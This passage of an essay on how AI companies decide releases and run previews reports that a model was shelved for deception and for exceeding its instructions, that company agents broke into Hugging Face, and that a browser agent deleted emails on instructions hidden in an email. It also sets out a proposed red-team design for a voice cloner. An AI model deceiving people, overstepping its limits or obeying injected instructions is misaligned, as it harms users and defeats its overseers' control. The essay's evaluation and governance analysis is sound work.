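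OpenAI had meanwhile paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of Astra and partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It explained the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and promised to revise the framework. The latest published version is still the one from April 2025.

OpenAI then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. In late September, it confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November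 (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*).

This is good evidence that a test result can stop a release, even at a company competing as hard as OpenAI. The reported reason was the company's own alignment testing, and there is no sign that preview partners influenced the decision. OpenAI seems to have learned something since the GPT-4o update, when it gave user ratings more weight than its testers' unease.

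The safety committee of OpenAI's board can also delay a launch. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the company's governance, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. OpenAI has published little about when or why these delays happened, so outsiders can't tell whether a partner's complaint ever reached the committee. Jackson credits OpenAI for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company shouldn't make such decisions on its own.

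### Who decides at Anthropic

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace.

The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Anthropic now promises to delay a "highly capable" model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In other cases, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing. "Highly capable" roughly means able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, so most previews would involve models well below that level.

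Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than for each release, although a significantly more capable model triggers a separate analysis. Staff draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about the risk assessment and any resulting deployment plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must approve the report.

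When Anthropic uses outside reviewers, they are in a stronger position than preview partners. They can't have a financial interest in the company, the trust has to approve them, and they publish their own comments within about 30 days. Those comments can embarrass Anthropic, but the reviewers can't block a launch. The policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

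Anthropic could use a partner's discovery as evidence in this process, and it says it will usually seek comments from trusted outsiders. But the policy covers only catastrophic risks. If Anthropic previewed a voice cloner and partners found that it made phone fraud twice as easy, the policy would not require a delay. The company would have to rely on its usage rules or its own judgement.

### Auditors and assessors

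On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm analysis *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) lists four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent auditor also checks them, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. The companies joined voluntarily, and the text suggests only that turning the steps into law might make sense "over time".

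The auditor's job is to check whether the controls work. This could help with previews, because an auditor could ask to see every partner complaint and how the company responded. But the Accord's four layers don't include a rule that a bad audit stops a release. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of each board committee by 31 January 2027, according to the broadcaster CNA. It's too early to judge the auditors.

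OpenAI has gone further in one respect, by agreeing to embedded assessments by four outside organisations, which it announced on 16 November (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company looking for signs that models try to subvert their own controls or those on their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models during training.

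According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can, depending on the project, see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Preview partners all get far less access than this.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the teams' members and choose which employees they speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad about the choice of organisations but thinks the deal falls short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September.

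Those criticisms seem right, but the title of the *Mother Jones* article goes too far. Apollo kept the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers will at least know how much to discount its findings. In June, METR (2026) similarly disclosed at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. It would be better if they had no such power, but readers who know about it can treat favourable sentences with more suspicion than unfavourable ones.

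The timetable also limits how much these assessors can influence any particular launch. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after announcing the agreements, and Apollo's four months will probably run until at least mid-March. The assessors' reports may well improve later decisions, but they will contain little about fraud or cloned voices, because all four projects are about how models behave and the company's ability to monitor that behaviour.

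### Two pilots with countable stages

In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers a preview of Claude for Chrome, which lets its model read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in a web browser. The main danger was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model read an email with instructions to delete messages, supposedly for security reasons, and deleted them without the user's confirmation.

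Anthropic had run 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. For four kinds of browser-specific attack, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero. The company said it wanted to get the rates much closer to zero before making the tool more widely available, but it didn't specify a target rate.

Anthropic opened the tool to everyone on its Max plan in November and to all paying subscribers in December. In November it also reported that an attacker combining several techniques succeeded about 1% of the time against a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and acknowledged that this was still a meaningful risk. The fall from 11.2% to 1% suggests a large improvement but doesn't measure it exactly, because the two tests were different.

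These figures are much more informative than a list of satisfied partners because they show outsiders what Anthropic measured before and after it added safeguards. But they came from Anthropic's own attacks, which it could have run without any subscribers. The 1,000 users were meant to show what happens on real websites, and Anthropic published far less about that. A target such as "below 2% on this set of attacks" would also have let outsiders check whether the results justified the wider release.

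Utah's pilot of AI prescribing, which began on 5 October 2026, has clearer stages. Nolla Health's AI can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, from a short list of creams and other skin products. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on a doctor checks a weekly sample.

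In the first stage, a doctor can stop a bad prescription, which protects the patient and provides evidence about the model. If the doctor finds no serious errors in 100 patients, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the serious error rate, and after 500 patients without one, the bound falls to 0.6%. These figures assume that the doctor notices every serious error, but a doctor who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may read the next one less carefully. The organisers could test for this by deliberately including a few wrong prescriptions.

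However, the number of patients alone is a poor reason to loosen supervision. An AI that made six serious mistakes in its first 100 cases shouldn't move to the next stage just because it has reached the 101st. Each stage needs a limit on errors as well as a patient count. Rare problems will also be slow to show up in the last stage. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, one of which is dangerous, a doctor who checks a random 50 each week will take 20 weeks on average to find a dangerous one.

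### A better preview for a voice cloner

A company deciding whether to release a voice cloner could combine the best parts of these arrangements. The numbers in this design are illustrative, and a real company would need to debate them with fraud experts.

It would still invite dubbing studios and speech clinics. It would also pay some likely victims, or their representatives, to take part: a bank's fraud team, a charity for older people, a domestic-violence charity, a voice actors' union and a few election officials. These participants have little to gain from a quick launch. It would also hire 30 attackers, including fraud investigators, security testers and several people with no special skills, and exempt them from the usual promise not to misuse the tool.

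Before anyone got access, the company would publish the following table.

| Risk | Test | Result that delays release |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning without consent | Each attacker tries to clone 10 volunteers, who have agreed to the test but will not record the consent sentence for the tool | One method works on three or more volunteers |
| Phone fraud | 600 test calls, half with the new tool and half with the best one already on sale | The trial can't rule out a rise of 10 percentage points in successful calls |
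| Untraceable clips | The company's detector checks 1,000 clips that testers have edited, compressed or played down a phone line | It misses more than 50 |
| Slow help for victims | Charities file 50 test complaints in several languages | Any cloned voice still works after 48 hours |
| Shutting out people who need it | 50 patients with speech impairments try to create a voice | More than five can't |

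The attackers could use rival tools to fake the consent sentence, since a real fraudster would. If all 30 attackers failed, the company still couldn't claim that its check was nearly perfect, because the upper bound on the share of similar attackers who would succeed, counting each attacker once regardless of attempts, would be nearly 10%.

For the phone calls, pairs of relatives would sign up together. One would let the researchers clone their voice. The other would agree to receive a fake call within the next two months and would get a six-digit code to keep secret. The call would succeed if the caller, sounding like the relative, persuaded the recipient to read out the code. Each caller would use both tools equally often, so that an unusually persuasive caller wouldn't distort the comparison. People who expect a fake call will be more suspicious than most victims, so the trial would probably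 understate how often real scams work, but the measured difference between the two tools should be more reliable.

Suppose 20% of calls succeed with the existing tool. If the new tool is no better, it has roughly an 86% chance of passing. If it raises the rate to 30%, it would pass in about one trial in 40. An inconclusive trial delays the release, so the company has a reason to make the trial large enough to give a clear result. Most companies would prefer the opposite rule, which allows release unless somebody proves harm, but a small and careless trial would then suit them best.

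The complaints test uses the slowest case because a median like Meta's can hide long waits. The patients' test is included because strict safeguards can also do harm. A patient who has lost her speech can't read out a consent sentence, so the company needs another way for her to prove that an old recording is hers. The attackers should try to abuse that method too.

The company would publish every result except the details of attacks that still worked. Partners could publish their own findings after 30 working days, as evaluators can under the EU's Code. If executives wanted to release the tool despite a failed test, the board would have to approve it and the company would have to publish the reasons. An independent auditor could check that nobody had changed the table without disclosing it.

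If the tool passed, the next stage would admit 1,000 customers, drawn at random from applicants who passed the same checks the company planned to use for the public. This would be the first stage to include people nobody had handpicked. Using an approach borrowed from Utah, staff would contact the speaker before each of the first 100 cloned voices could be used, contact the next 400 speakers afterwards, and then check a weekly sample. Staff would have to find the contact details themselves, since a fraudster could supply an accomplice's number.

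All voices would stay on the company's servers, so the company could switch any of them off. After two confirmed cases of cloning without consent, it would allow no new voices until it had found the cause. The company could reverse this stage, but it couldn't recall clips that customers had already downloaded.

The preview would cost roughly half a million dollars. At $100 an hour, 30 attackers working 20 hours each would cost $60,000. Volunteers and callers might cost another $85,000, and ten organisations representing victims might cost $100,000. Three researchers for four months might cost $240,000. The delay would probably be much more expensive. If the company expected to earn $5 million a month from the tool, waiting four months would postpone $20 million in sales, and some customers would go to a rival and stay there. Patients would also wait longer for treatment, unless the clinics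 in the preview could treat them in the meantime.

The preview would still miss a good deal. If none of the 1,000 customers misused the tool, the rule of three would still allow a misuse rate of up to 3 in 1,000, or about 3,000 misusers among a million customers. Professional fraudsters might notice that the company was watching closely and wait for the full launch. Four months is also too short to reveal harms from long use, or how banks would respond. The results would apply only to the tool that the company tested. If the company removed the consent check a year later to keep up with a competitor, it would have to run the attackers' test again when it was least inclined to do so.
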